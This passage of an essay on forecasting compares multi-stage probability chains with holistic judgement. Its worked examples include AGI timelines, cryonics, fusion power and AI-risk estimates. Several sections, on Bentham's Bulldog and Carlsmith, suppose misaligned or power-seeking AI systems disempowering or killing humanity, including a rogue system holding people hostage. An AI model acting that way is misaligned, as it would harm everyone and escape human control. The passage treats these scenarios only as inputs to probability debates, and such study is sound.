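This answers the crudest version of the objection, but the structure still keeps the final estimate low. If the first three steps were certain, the remaining seven would limit the answer to about 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. None of those seven figures looks extreme. The last five alone multiply to 38%, so the chain implies a 62% chance that something derails a world otherwise on course. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. Getting above 10% would require an average of more than 79% across ten steps, which people who avoid extreme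 answers will rarely produce.

Critics on the forum where Sanders discussed the paper found more specific faults. One argued that the chain lists events that could slow progress but none that could speed it up. The critic suggested adding three surprises, each with a 5% chance of putting a lagging world back on track. The chance of at least one would be about 14%, which would raise the total from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, the total would still be around 3%. The critic admitted that a surprise would be unlikely to close the gap if progress were decades behind, so even 1% may be generous. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had not given these scenarios any explicit probability, and that doing so would be "very reasonable" and would produce much higher numbers. His reply seriously weakens the claim that they had not missed other routes, because a neglected route with a 2% chance would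 add more to the total than the whole 0.4% chain.

The same critic questioned the 30% risk that war would derail progress. Much of that risk came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made. But the estimate for war already assumes that the fifth step has succeeded and chip production has expanded massively, presumably with much of it outside Taiwan. Sanders agreed that their figure might be too high because they had relied too much on where factories were in 2023. This is the mistake Yudkowsky describes, which the paper had set out to avoid.

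Sanders conceded less about the steps as a whole. When critics said that some were unnecessary, or that progress on algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, he answered that leaving out a step amounts to giving it a probability of 100%. He did not think it certain, for example, that AGIs would learn every task faster than people, since self-driving cars had taken far longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to delete a step, but it does not address the trade-off between algorithms and chips. A world with much better algorithms would need fewer chips, so the two steps should be considered together.

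A commenter also noticed that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer used self-driving cars as evidence for several separate difficulties. If the cars were slow to learn because the algorithms were poor, their slowness is not much evidence that the computers were too weak. Lowering the probabilities of both steps because of the same slow progress counts that evidence twice and makes the product of the probabilities too low.

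Developments up to 2026 bear on some steps much more than others. The gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad supports the first step, on algorithms, and to some extent the second, on learning speed, but it shows almost nothing about robots. Its support for the second step is limited because a computer can attempt and check mathematics quickly, much as it can play itself at Go, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 40% on tasks that give slow feedback. Their example was a chef who refines a recipe by baking a hundred soufflés one after another, which an AI chef could not do any faster. Progress with driverless taxis bears more directly on the second step, because cars too have to learn from the physical world. Changes in the price of running AI models bear on the third step, and the construction of chip factories and power stations bears on the fifth.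 Decisions by governments or AI companies to slow down bear on the sixth and seventh steps and would lower the total probability.

A single advance could also raise the probabilities of several steps at once. Suppose a more efficient way of learning persuaded someone to raise the first three probabilities from 60%, 40% and 16% to 80%, 60% and 40%. The total would rise fivefold to 2%, although no single step's probability had risen by more than a factor of 2.5. Anyone updating the paper's estimates should therefore revise related steps together.

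### Bentham's Bulldog and the risk from AI

About ten years after Yudkowsky named the fallacy, the same argument arose over his own forecast. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone. He divided this outcome into five stages. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, and a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods fail as well. He then gave a 40% chance that people do not shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%, and he called it "totally fucking insane" that the risk was so high.

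Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He argued that his chain differed from Silver's because Trump would very likely pass the later stages if he passed the first few, whereas a misaligned AI might still fail to kill everyone. He also argued that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. If five stages each have a 90% chance, the chance that all five happen is only 59%.

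An alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The researcher agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that Bentham's Bulldog had avoided the most obvious errors, but thought that saying one has conditioned on the earlier stages is not enough. The researcher mainly objected that he had justified moderate probabilities by taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning roughly that he had judged it as one of many uncertain claims. By the same reasoning, someone could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels about right for a year one knows little about. The total risk of extinction would then be 63%. The researcher did not endorse this figure, but the example shows that moderate-sounding numbers can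 produce alarming forecasts as easily as comforting ones, depending on whether the chain leads to survival or to disaster.

The blogger's own numbers give some support to the complaint. He thought ordinary training had a 70% chance of producing safe AI, and that if it failed, more sophisticated methods would have the same 70% chance. But the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that alignment is hard, which should lower his confidence in the other methods. If he lowered that second 70% to 50%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, his total would rise from 2.6% to 6.5%. The change to the shutdown estimate is more doubtful, since people may be readier to shut AI systems down if the systems misbehave openly. Even both changes together would leave him far below Yudkowsky. To reach 90%, he would have to average 98% across the five stages, which would take a different view of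 AI as well as more careful conditioning.

Routes that the five stages leave out make a bigger difference to his total. The MIRI researcher listed several. People might deliberately use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if most others were safe, or humans might gradually lose influence without any decisive takeover. Bentham's Bulldog had separately given the first of these 8%, three times the 2.6% he got by multiplying his five stages, so the 2.6% leaves out most of the danger from AI that he himself saw.

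The two also discovered that they had understood some stages differently. The 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence included the possibility of a worldwide ban. The researcher thought this was a poor reason for optimism, because people still had to decide whether to impose a ban. The researcher had also taken the second stage to mean one specific technique, in which developers train an AI to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, but Bentham's Bulldog had meant ordinary alignment methods in general. The researcher learned this only after publishing the reply, and added a correction.

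## The case for weighing several perspectives

Yudkowsky advises forecasters to avoid long chains altogether. A milder response is to do the calculation but treat its result as one piece of evidence among several. Holden Karnofsky defended this approach in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). GiveWell, which he co-founded, recommends charities to donors, so he often had to compare things as different as mosquito nets and research on global catastrophes.

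In what Karnofsky calls *sequence thinking*, a person builds a single model of a question, makes a best guess about each part and accepts whatever follows. Multiplying a chain of probabilities is an example. In *cluster thinking*, the person looks at the question from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against one another. A perspective can be a detailed calculation, expert opinion or a crude pattern, such as similar plans having turned out badly.

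Karnofsky warns readers not to confuse the distinction between sequence and cluster thinking with the one between calculation and intuition. Cluster thinkers calculate too, but they limit how much any one calculation can affect their decision.

### Vaccines and space colonies

Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to help people eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then adjusts for doubts. They halve the estimate for vaccines because the charity may have understated its costs or overstated its evidence, and halve it again because the charity may be less competent than it looks. They cut the estimate for space research by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about competence, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccines,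 and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better track record.

These cuts leave a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second, which is only enough to cancel out an advantage of 2,000 to one. If the donor originally thought space research did 200 billion times as much good per dollar, they would still think it did 100 million times as much after the cuts.

A donor who uses cluster thinking considers the same facts and chooses the vaccines. The calculation for space research gives a higher number, but the donor has little confidence in it, so it counts as one weak point in that charity's favour. The calculation for vaccines also gives a good result and is unlikely to be badly wrong. Expert opinion, the track record and the quality of the organisation all favour vaccines, and the donor is fairly sure of each.

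Carl Shulman, who commented on the essay, suspected that people get such enormous gaps between causes by counting remote benefits for one and ignoring them for the other. Vaccinating children, for example, also affects future generations. Karnofsky agreed that counting remote benefits for both causes would narrow the gap, but thought that guesses about remote effects were so uncertain that they could still outweigh everything else.

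The space calculation lacks what Karnofsky calls *robustness*. A view is robust if it would probably stay the same after more information, more perspectives and better thinking. A 50% chance that a coin lands heads is a robust estimate, because little we could learn before the toss would change it. A 50% chance that a charity fails for some unforeseen reason is much less robust. A sequence thinker normally treats the two estimates alike, whereas a cluster thinker gives the second much less weight. A cluster thinker therefore gives no more weight to a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another than to a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

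Giving an argument little weight is different from giving its conclusion a low probability. Suppose a forecaster distrusts a calculation that puts the risk of some catastrophe at 40%. They should stay close to the probability their other evidence supports, which might be more than 40%.

Cluster thinkers also tend to practise what Karnofsky calls *regression to normality*, demanding more robust support for stranger conclusions. He gives the example of a drunk person with an excellent reason to jump from a height. They could allow for being drunk by discounting the benefits of jumping, but they would have to choose the discount while drunk. They would be safer with a firm limit on how much any strange argument can influence their decision.

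### Hanson's ten steps

Karnofsky's standard example of sequence thinking is Robin Hanson's 2009 case for cryonics, which had ten steps instead of the eight in his later polls. Hanson gave nine of the steps 80% each and gave 50% to the other, that brain science would develop workable models of the relevant types of brain cell. The product is 6.7%. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson calculated that even a 5% chance of revival was worth $125,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, about the price of the most expensive cryonics contract.

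Karnofsky points out that a single bad estimate can ruin such an argument, even if the other nine are perfect. If the 50% should have been one in 100,000, the chance of revival falls to about one in 750,000, which is worth less than four dollars by Hanson's method. Overlooking a condition with a one in 100,000 chance of being met would do similar damage. Karnofsky therefore expects chains to make unusual plans look too promising, whereas Yudkowsky expects them to make unusual events look too unlikely.

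One of Hanson's readers did think that he had badly overestimated a step. The reader accepted all ten steps but gave the brain-cell models 0.1%, and several other steps 5% or 10%. They reported a total of around one in a billion, "which seems about right to me", but their ten figures multiply to about one in 7 million. Their overall impression was too vague for them to notice an error of more than a hundredfold, so it gave little independent support to the calculation.

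The economist Bryan Caplan objected to a different step after Hanson explained the argument to him over lunch. Caplan writes in *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, on Bet On It, that he was fairly willing to defer to Hanson on the science. But Hanson expected to be revived as a computer simulation of his brain, and Caplan thought that such a simulation would be someone else. Hanson had assigned 80% to this step, that the simulation would be worth identifying with. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan put his own chance of being physically revived, the only kind of revival he counted, at less than one in a billion.

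The chain helped show where the two economists disagreed. It also shows why a cluster thinker would be wary of the 6.7%. Even a reader who finds no mistake in Hanson's reasoning can see that thoughtful people give some of his steps a probability close to zero, and that his total depends on those people being wrong.

### What an overall judgement can add

People may know more than they can put into a model. Daniel Kahneman had long studied the failures of intuition and Gary Klein its successes, but they found that they mostly agreed when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together in 2009. The paper describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers identified the signs they were using by asking them about particular cases.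 Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A step-by-step diagnosis based on the textbooks would have left them out.

Karnofsky thinks good cluster thinkers sometimes rely on evidence of this kind. When asked to explain their view, they give one rather unconvincing reason, because they can't list the many patterns that influenced them. Listeners may underestimate how much evidence these thinkers have.

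Weighing perspectives also resembles a method that works well elsewhere. Karnofsky says that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics usually combine several models and prevent any one from dominating. He quotes Nate Silver, who reports Tetlock's view that good forecasters do in their heads what a group does when it pools opinions. Combining estimates helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose four estimates of a quantity have independent errors and are each typically wrong by a factor of three. Their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7. Combining the estimates does not reduce an error that all four share.

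The 2016 Republican race shows how a second perspective can improve a forecast. In late March, a forecaster who gave the prediction markets even half the weight would have come much closer to the actual result than one who relied on Silver's six stages alone.

### Can anyone have a trained sense of the unprecedented?

Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, since burning buildings often give signs before they collapse and a commander may attend fires for more than a decade. Poker players do too, despite the luck involved, because good bets pay off over many hands. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions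 only under specifiable conditions.

Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the opposite category, along with stock picking. They describe it as, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Their main evidence is Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated specialists forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

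By these standards, nobody has a trained sense of whether a transformative technology will arrive or what it will do. No forecaster has watched several societies develop advanced AI, and forecasts for 2070 bring no quick feedback. Superforecasters have had plenty of clear feedback, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. AI researchers get quick feedback on their experiments. This may show them which methods work, but it teaches them little about how governments would respond to a disaster. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill *fractionated expertise*. They consider it normal among professionals and think it can cause overconfidence, because people find it hard to tell where their own skill ends.

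Forecasters also cannot rely on how sure they feel. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain that he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. He and Klein add that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Cluster thinkers may therefore mistake five perspectives for five separate confirmations when all of them depend on the opinions of the same few experts.

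The same conditions are a reason to doubt most of the numbers in a chain. Karnofsky notes that sequence thinkers also rely on intuition when they guess important inputs, often about things that are very hard to intuit, such as the value of colonising space. A person with no trained sense of whether AI will disempower humanity also lacks one for Carlsmith's fifth premise. Breaking the question up can still help, because forecasters may have good evidence about some of the steps, such as the first two in Hanson's polls. Statistical formulas can outperform people even where the cues are weak, because formulas apply the cues consistently. But Kahneman and Klein say that building a formula takes a body of similar cases, which we don't have for unprecedented events.

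### Hidden weights

Outsiders can rarely check how a cluster thinker weighed the evidence. Helen Toner, another commenter on the GiveWell essay, observed that someone drawing on many perspectives looks much like someone who is rationalising, since both produce a new argument whenever they lose one. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried about doing this himself, because a person with ten arguments for a view can dismiss the loss of one when nine remain. He suggested reviewing the remaining arguments each time one is seriously weakened.

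Karnofsky conceded much of this. He said he often mistakes sound cluster thinking for rationalisation and the reverse, and usually needs a lot of thought to tell them apart. Until he decides, he gives the person's view an intermediate weight. He also agreed that sequence thinking may protect better against rationalisation, provided people seek out criticism of their models.

Hidden weights can also reduce accuracy. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give the test's 11 scales, then used those weights in a formula to diagnose new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians did not apply their own weights consistently. Goldberg could show this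 only because he had an independent diagnosis for every patient. People who forecast remote events are probably no more consistent than the clinicians, but their judgments can't be checked in this way.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky had long favoured formal adjustments for uncertainty while admitting that they were very hard to make explicit. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, he tried to write down the ideal process that he thinks both styles imperfectly approximate. In his worked example, three models estimate the value of an action. The first has an average of about 156 billion because it allows for rare but enormous benefits, while the other two have averages of about 2,500. To combine them, he multiplied the three models' probabilities for each outcome, took the cube root and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. The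 combined average was about 5,300. Under this rule, an outcome becomes very unlikely if even one model gives it a probability near zero, so the first model's enormous benefits nearly disappear.

Beckstead asked why Karnofsky had not given each model a probability of being right and used those probabilities to weight the average of their answers. With that rule, even a 1% chance that the first model was right would push the average above 1.5 billion. Karnofsky replied that the rule would be correct if exactly one model were true, but that perspectives are usually overlapping ways of looking at the same question.

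This choice matters for ordinary probabilities too. If one perspective puts an event at 40% and another puts it at 0.1%, a simple average gives 20%, whereas Karnofsky's rule gives 2.5%. If a forecaster reports only a final number, readers can't tell which rule they used, or whether they used one. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, argued that when two models produce confident estimates this far apart, one is probably badly wrong. A forecaster should then look for the mistake before settling on a number in the middle.

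### When the strange conclusion is true

Robert Wiblin worried that cluster thinkers would fail to react to important discoveries. He imagined a donor who believes nothing exists beyond the solar system, gives space colonisation the highest possible score for importance, and still prefers another charity. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, but the donor's choice does not change because the score is already at its maximum. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails worst when the stakes are highest. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought that an ideal reasoner might properly make the same choice after the discovery, and that examples like the drunk person show that sequence thinking can lead to plainly irrational choices as well as ones that usually turn out badly.

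Beckstead put a similar worry more concretely. He wanted a method that would let him refuse to do something he could imagine causing a nuclear meltdown, when the only arguments for doing it were that refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy. Karnofsky answered that certainty only sets an upper limit on how much an argument can matter. A moderately certain argument can matter a great deal if it concerns something very important, while an extremely uncertain one can matter only a little. This would let Beckstead refuse if the argument that the action could cause a meltdown were fairly solid, but arguments about transformative futures are often extremely uncertain.

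He has made this kind of mistake himself. He writes that he at first resisted other people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but later decided that those people had done more thorough research than he had realised. He also admits that regression to normality can encourage people to conform to very bad beliefs, and thinks that most people practise far too much of it.

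The worry is more serious for forecasts than for decisions. Karnofsky was defending a way to choose between actions, and he says that cluster thinkers often make a choice without settling what they believe. His donor picks the vaccines without deciding how likely space colonisation is. A drunk person should stay away from the edge even if their argument for jumping might be sound, because being wrong would be disastrous. The same caution does not justify lowering a forecast. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of upheaval, saying 3% because upheavals are strange is a mistake. A forecaster can still use the fact that most predictions of upheaval fail, but should treat it as evidence about this prediction and state how much weight it gets, so that others can question it.

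### Keeping the discussion going

Cluster thinkers may say that they see no problem with an argument but are "not placing much weight on it anyway". This can exasperate people who argue step by step, because it seems to leave nothing to discuss. Karnofsky suggests asking how uncertain the argument is and whether different kinds of argument support the same conclusion. He took the case for helping poor people abroad more seriously after learning that people he respected agreed with it, that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, and that aid agencies had helped eradicate smallpox. Together these facts made the conclusion more robust, though none of them answered a specific objection.

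Carlsmith could respond in the same way to a reader who accepts all six of his probabilities but distrusts the 5%. He could look for better evidence for a probability they already agree on, since a well-supported 40% deserves more weight than a guess of 40%. He could also look for an argument for the same conclusion that does not depend on his premises.

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, but he believes the world needs more sequence thinking. It lets people follow an idea that experts and conventional wisdom reject, which he thinks is how many scientific breakthroughs happen. At GiveWell, he found that estimating the cost of saving a life was more useful for exposing questions and disagreements than for ranking charities. He has also noticed that sequence thinkers tend to ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply, while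 cluster thinkers often start with sensible beliefs and improve less with study.

Karnofsky thinks that understanding a subject deeply includes being able to predict well in radically unfamiliar circumstances, where familiar patterns may no longer hold. Forecasters of transformative change need this ability more than most, so his own account gives them a strong reason to build explicit models. But he also thinks that people gain such understanding only if they keep testing and challenging their models, and a forecast about 2070 gives few chances to do that.

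## The case for holding intuitions accountable to explicit models

Karnofsky's cluster thinkers may overrule a calculation without being able to say exactly why. Some forecasters hold themselves to a stricter rule. They build an explicit model, even if they have to guess the inputs, and compare its result with their overall impression. Their final estimate can differ from the model's, but they must give a reason when it does.

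Scott Alexander defends using guessed inputs in the Slate Star Codex post *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He recalls a student at a reasoning workshop who refused to estimate the chance that his computer would break down in a given month, because any number would be made up. Alexander thinks a made-up 5% is still worth having because, even if the true figure is 20%, it reflects the knowledge that computers seldom break.

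That only shows that a guess is better than nothing. Alexander's stronger claim is that arithmetic with guessed inputs often beats intuition, and he uses a well-known problem about breast cancer screening to illustrate it. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is then

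(1% × 80%) ÷ (1% × 80% + 99% × 9.6%) = 7.8%.

Most doctors say about 80%. Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and guesses 3%. The formula then gives 20%. A guess of 10%, ten times too high, gives 48%. Both results are too high, but they are closer to the correct answer than the intuitive 80%.

The doctor is certain to have the right formula, but forecasters of transformative events are not, and good inputs will not correct a chain that has the wrong steps. Alexander wants people to use the model as a second opinion, from a process that has no common sense but whose biases differ from ours. He doesn't want them to obey it, because a calculation with tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs can persuade someone to give everything they own to a crazy cult, which people easily reject by intuition. They may still decide by intuition after seeing the numbers.

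One reader replied that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to check how much the conclusion changes when the numbers do. Another said an easy way to check is to make up the numbers more than once and distrust the result if it changes too much. Alexander agreed that such checks help and that people should label made-up numbers as made up.

### Comparing the two answers

A forecaster can turn this position into a procedure:

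1. Write down a direct estimate before doing any calculation.
2. Break the question into parts, estimate each one and combine them.
3. Compare the two answers.
4. Look for the step, the missing route or the difference in wording that explains the gap.
5. Revise whichever answer has the weaker support, or both.
6. Record what changed and why.

Suppose someone directly estimates a 10% chance that nuclear fusion will supply most of the world's electricity in 2070. They then break this outcome into a chain of steps: engineers make a reactor that generates power reliably (50%), its electricity becomes cheaper than the alternatives (40%), the largest economies license it widely (25%), and industry builds enough reactors in time (20%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 1%.

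No single figure has to be badly wrong to produce a gap of this size. Raising each of the four by a factor of about 1.8, to 89%, 71%, 44% and 36%, would bring the product to 10%. The forecaster therefore has to look for specific mistakes, and might find any of these:

| What the forecaster finds | Correction | New position |
|---|---|---|
| They judged licensing and construction by today's attitudes, without assuming that cheap fusion already exists. | Licensing rises to 60% and construction to 50%. | The chain gives 6%. |
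| Governments might build fusion plants for energy security even if the electricity costs more. | Add a separate route with a 4% chance. | The original chain and the new route give 5%. |
| The direct estimate was really about fusion supplying some electricity, which is much easier than supplying most of it. | Estimate the right event, at 2%. | The direct estimate is 2%, near the chain's 1%. |
| They can find no mistake on either side. | None. | The gap remains, and the forecaster reports both numbers. |

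The forecaster can also test the direct estimate by working out what it implies about the steps. They gave the first two steps a joint chance of 20%, so a total of 10% implies that fusion, if it became cheap and reliable, would have a 50% chance of supplying most of the world's electricity by 2070. If they think that building the plants alone would probably take until after 2070, the 10% is too high.

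If they can't explain the gap, they may still need one number. The geometric mean of 10% and 1% is about 3%, which is a reasonable compromise if neither answer seems better supported. But they should say it is a compromise, because a reader might otherwise take it for a model's output.

A forecaster who made the first two corrections in the table would get 6% from the chain and 4% from the extra route, for a total of 10%, which matches the direct estimate. That might vindicate the direct estimate, or it might mean that the forecaster stopped looking for mistakes once the two answers agreed.

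### Why the overall judgement should come late

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman would have objected to the procedure's first step. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which he wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony for MIT Sloan Management Review, sets out a method called the mediating assessments protocol for choices such as whether one company should buy another. People form an overall impression quickly, from little evidence, and are slow to change it. They ask questions that confirm it and read ambiguous facts in its favour. Someone who has already written "10%" may therefore choose step probabilities that produce the same figure.

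Under the protocol, decision makers choose a handful of key factors in advance and rate each one separately, using only the evidence that bears on it. They discuss the decision as a whole only when all the ratings are complete, unless they discover something that settles the matter at once, such as accounting fraud. In a company takeover, each chapter of the research report would end with a rating of how strong its evidence was for or against the deal. The board would review these ratings one by one before discussing the deal as a whole. Kahneman told an interviewer, as NZ Herald reported, that one essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition".

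The method grew out of the Israeli army interviews that had given Kahneman misplaced confidence. In 1956 he replaced the interviewers' overall ratings with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than an intuitive judgement from an unstructured interview. An intuitive prediction made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

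This is some of the best support for the whole position, because both the model and the intuition added something. However, the army could later see how recruits performed, and its interviewers met many similar people, so the result does not show that a delayed impression of the year 2070 is accurate. The evidence for the business version is weaker still. A venture capital firm that adopted it said that it saved time and improved several investment decisions, but Kahneman and his colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effects will take years.

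Forecasters can keep the advantages of both sequences by making two direct estimates, one written down and put away at the start and another made after estimating the steps. The early estimate keeps them from misremembering their first view. The later one is the kind of informed judgement that did well in the army. With more people, one group can estimate the probability directly while another estimates the steps, so that neither group influences the other.

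Forecasters must change the rule about separate ratings before using it, though. Kahneman and his colleagues want each rating to ignore the other factors, so that an impressive product demonstration does not improve the rating of the managers. The conditional probabilities in a chain can't be estimated that way. Someone estimating how likely governments would be to license fusion needs to assume that it has become cheap, but a colleague's estimate of the probability of that can stay hidden from them.

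The protocol also leaves the final weighing to judgement. Kahneman and his colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition, and partly because factors may interact. Avoiding fixed weights makes the method easier to adopt, but some of the problem of hidden weights remains. A board could see seven poor ratings and approve the deal anyway. Forecasters who want to be accountable would also require the board to explain why.

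### How Carlsmith checked his own number

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith rewrote his six premises as three because he knew that a long chain might make his estimate too low. He kept the 65% chance that people become able to build the dangerous kind of system. He gave 35% to alignment being much harder than building misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy, and 20% to such systems then causing an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six premises.

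Yudkowsky describes a reluctance to give high probabilities, and shortening the chain guards against it. If that reluctance had lowered Carlsmith's total, the shorter version should have produced a noticeably higher number.

He also reworded both versions to ask for the chance that each thing would go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Rewording might help someone who answers differently when a question sounds hopeful, but it would not help someone who merely avoids extremes, because a person who says 80% where they should say 95% will also say 20% where they should say 5%.

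The agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith deliberately made his probabilities consistent across them and was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted that it did much to remove bias. A better test would have been to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

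He then said he would probably add a percentage point or two for the power-seeking scenarios that his premises leave out. He called this adjustment "especially unprincipled", but readers can see and disagree with it. With two extra points, the omitted scenarios would make up a little over a quarter of the total risk.

Carlsmith handled two other doubts less openly. He suspected that visions of the future "of this type" usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Also, most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to "hazily incorporate" both doubts into his six probabilities, so readers can't tell whether he would have given 6% or 20% without them. If somebody showed that such visions come true more often than he supposed, he would not know how much to raise his estimate.

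Karnofsky shows how to make this sort of doubt easier to examine. He thinks that people who call a forecast too wild usually have in mind some simple view that makes it improbable, and that they can state this view and check it. For example, AI that automated scientific research might make the world economy grow by 100% a year, whereas it has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky accepts that this is a good reason to doubt very early dates. But he adds that growth mostly accelerated over longer stretches of history, and that one extrapolation of the long trend predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, produced the main reports he relies on, so a sceptic may want to check them, which is much easier than checking a feeling.

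Stating the starting point also shows how strong the remaining evidence must be. The report that ignored almost everything about AI gave human-level AI an 8% chance by 2036 and 13% by 2060. Karnofsky gives transformative AI more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Moving from 8% to 10% requires evidence that is only about 1.3 times as likely if AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not, while moving from 13% to 50% requires a ratio of nearly seven for 2060. His 2060 estimate therefore depends far more on what he believes about AI research than his 2036 estimate does.

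### When the gut should overrule the chain

Carlsmith later raised his 5% estimate because he expected to feel less safe than that number implied once the dangerous systems existed. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why he gave that expected fear so much weight.

People often fail to feel what they believe. Carlsmith compares young men leaving for war, who may know that some of their friends will die but don't expect it in the way they will after reaching the trenches. He gives an example about GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable, in which case the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50%, and that the risk is otherwise 10%. The overall risk is

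80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%.

Someone thinking about this from a distance may imagine GPT-6 so faintly that they put the risk at only 20% even if it is frighteningly capable. Their overall estimate is then 18%. If they later see such a system and jump to 50%, they had underestimated the danger. Carlsmith imagines them agreeing to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be that capable. The ticket pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. They accept the price because they expect the ticket to be worth $20, but when the time comes they think it is worth $50.

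Forecasters can look for this mistake in advance, because a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If they give an event probability *p* and think there is a chance *q* that they will later give it at least *x* times as much, the average is at least *q* × *x* × *p*. That cannot exceed *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

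The rule is most restrictive for people who give very small estimates. Someone who accepts Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% should put the chance of ever raising it to 1% at no more than 1 in 50,000. If they think an impressive new AI system is quite likely to appear, and that it might well raise their estimate to 1%, their present estimate is too low.

The rule allows some predictable changes. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone travelling down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is deadly, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign a mile downstream confirming this. They should therefore be 80% confident that they will pass no sign and raise their estimate of the risk to 10%. The other 20% of the time the risk falls to zero, so the average is still 8%.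 Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but probably safe may expect to become somewhat more worried before becoming less worried.

None of this settles whether intuition or the step-by-step estimate is right. Carlsmith's expected fear showed that two of his beliefs conflicted. He could have removed the conflict by deciding that his future fear would be excessive, and he says that the choice takes judgement. A nervous flyer should not raise their estimate of a crash today because they know they will panic on the plane. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then. This is a sensible reason, though his future self will have no trained intuition about such machines either.

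He does offer a useful clue about when intuition has fallen behind. In 2023 he read a paper in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet he would have given a very high probability to seeing such an experiment, and a friend had predicted much the same thing months before. Reacting to news that one fully expected suggests that one's intuition had not reflected what one already knew.

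### Models of when AI will automate coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this approach to estimate when AI will reach certain milestones. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop, and around the beginning of 2026 it released the AI Futures Model, a quantitative model that produces a range of dates for each milestone, with a probability for each date. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model's inputs include trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and assumptions about the growth of computing power and human labour.

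The group's members then make all-things-considered estimates, which account for what the model omits. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by the middle of 2028, and a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that something outside the model, such as a war, delays it for years. The probability by that date falls to 85% × 50%, or about 43%, and the median date moves later. A reader who thinks 15% is too high can undo the adjustment.

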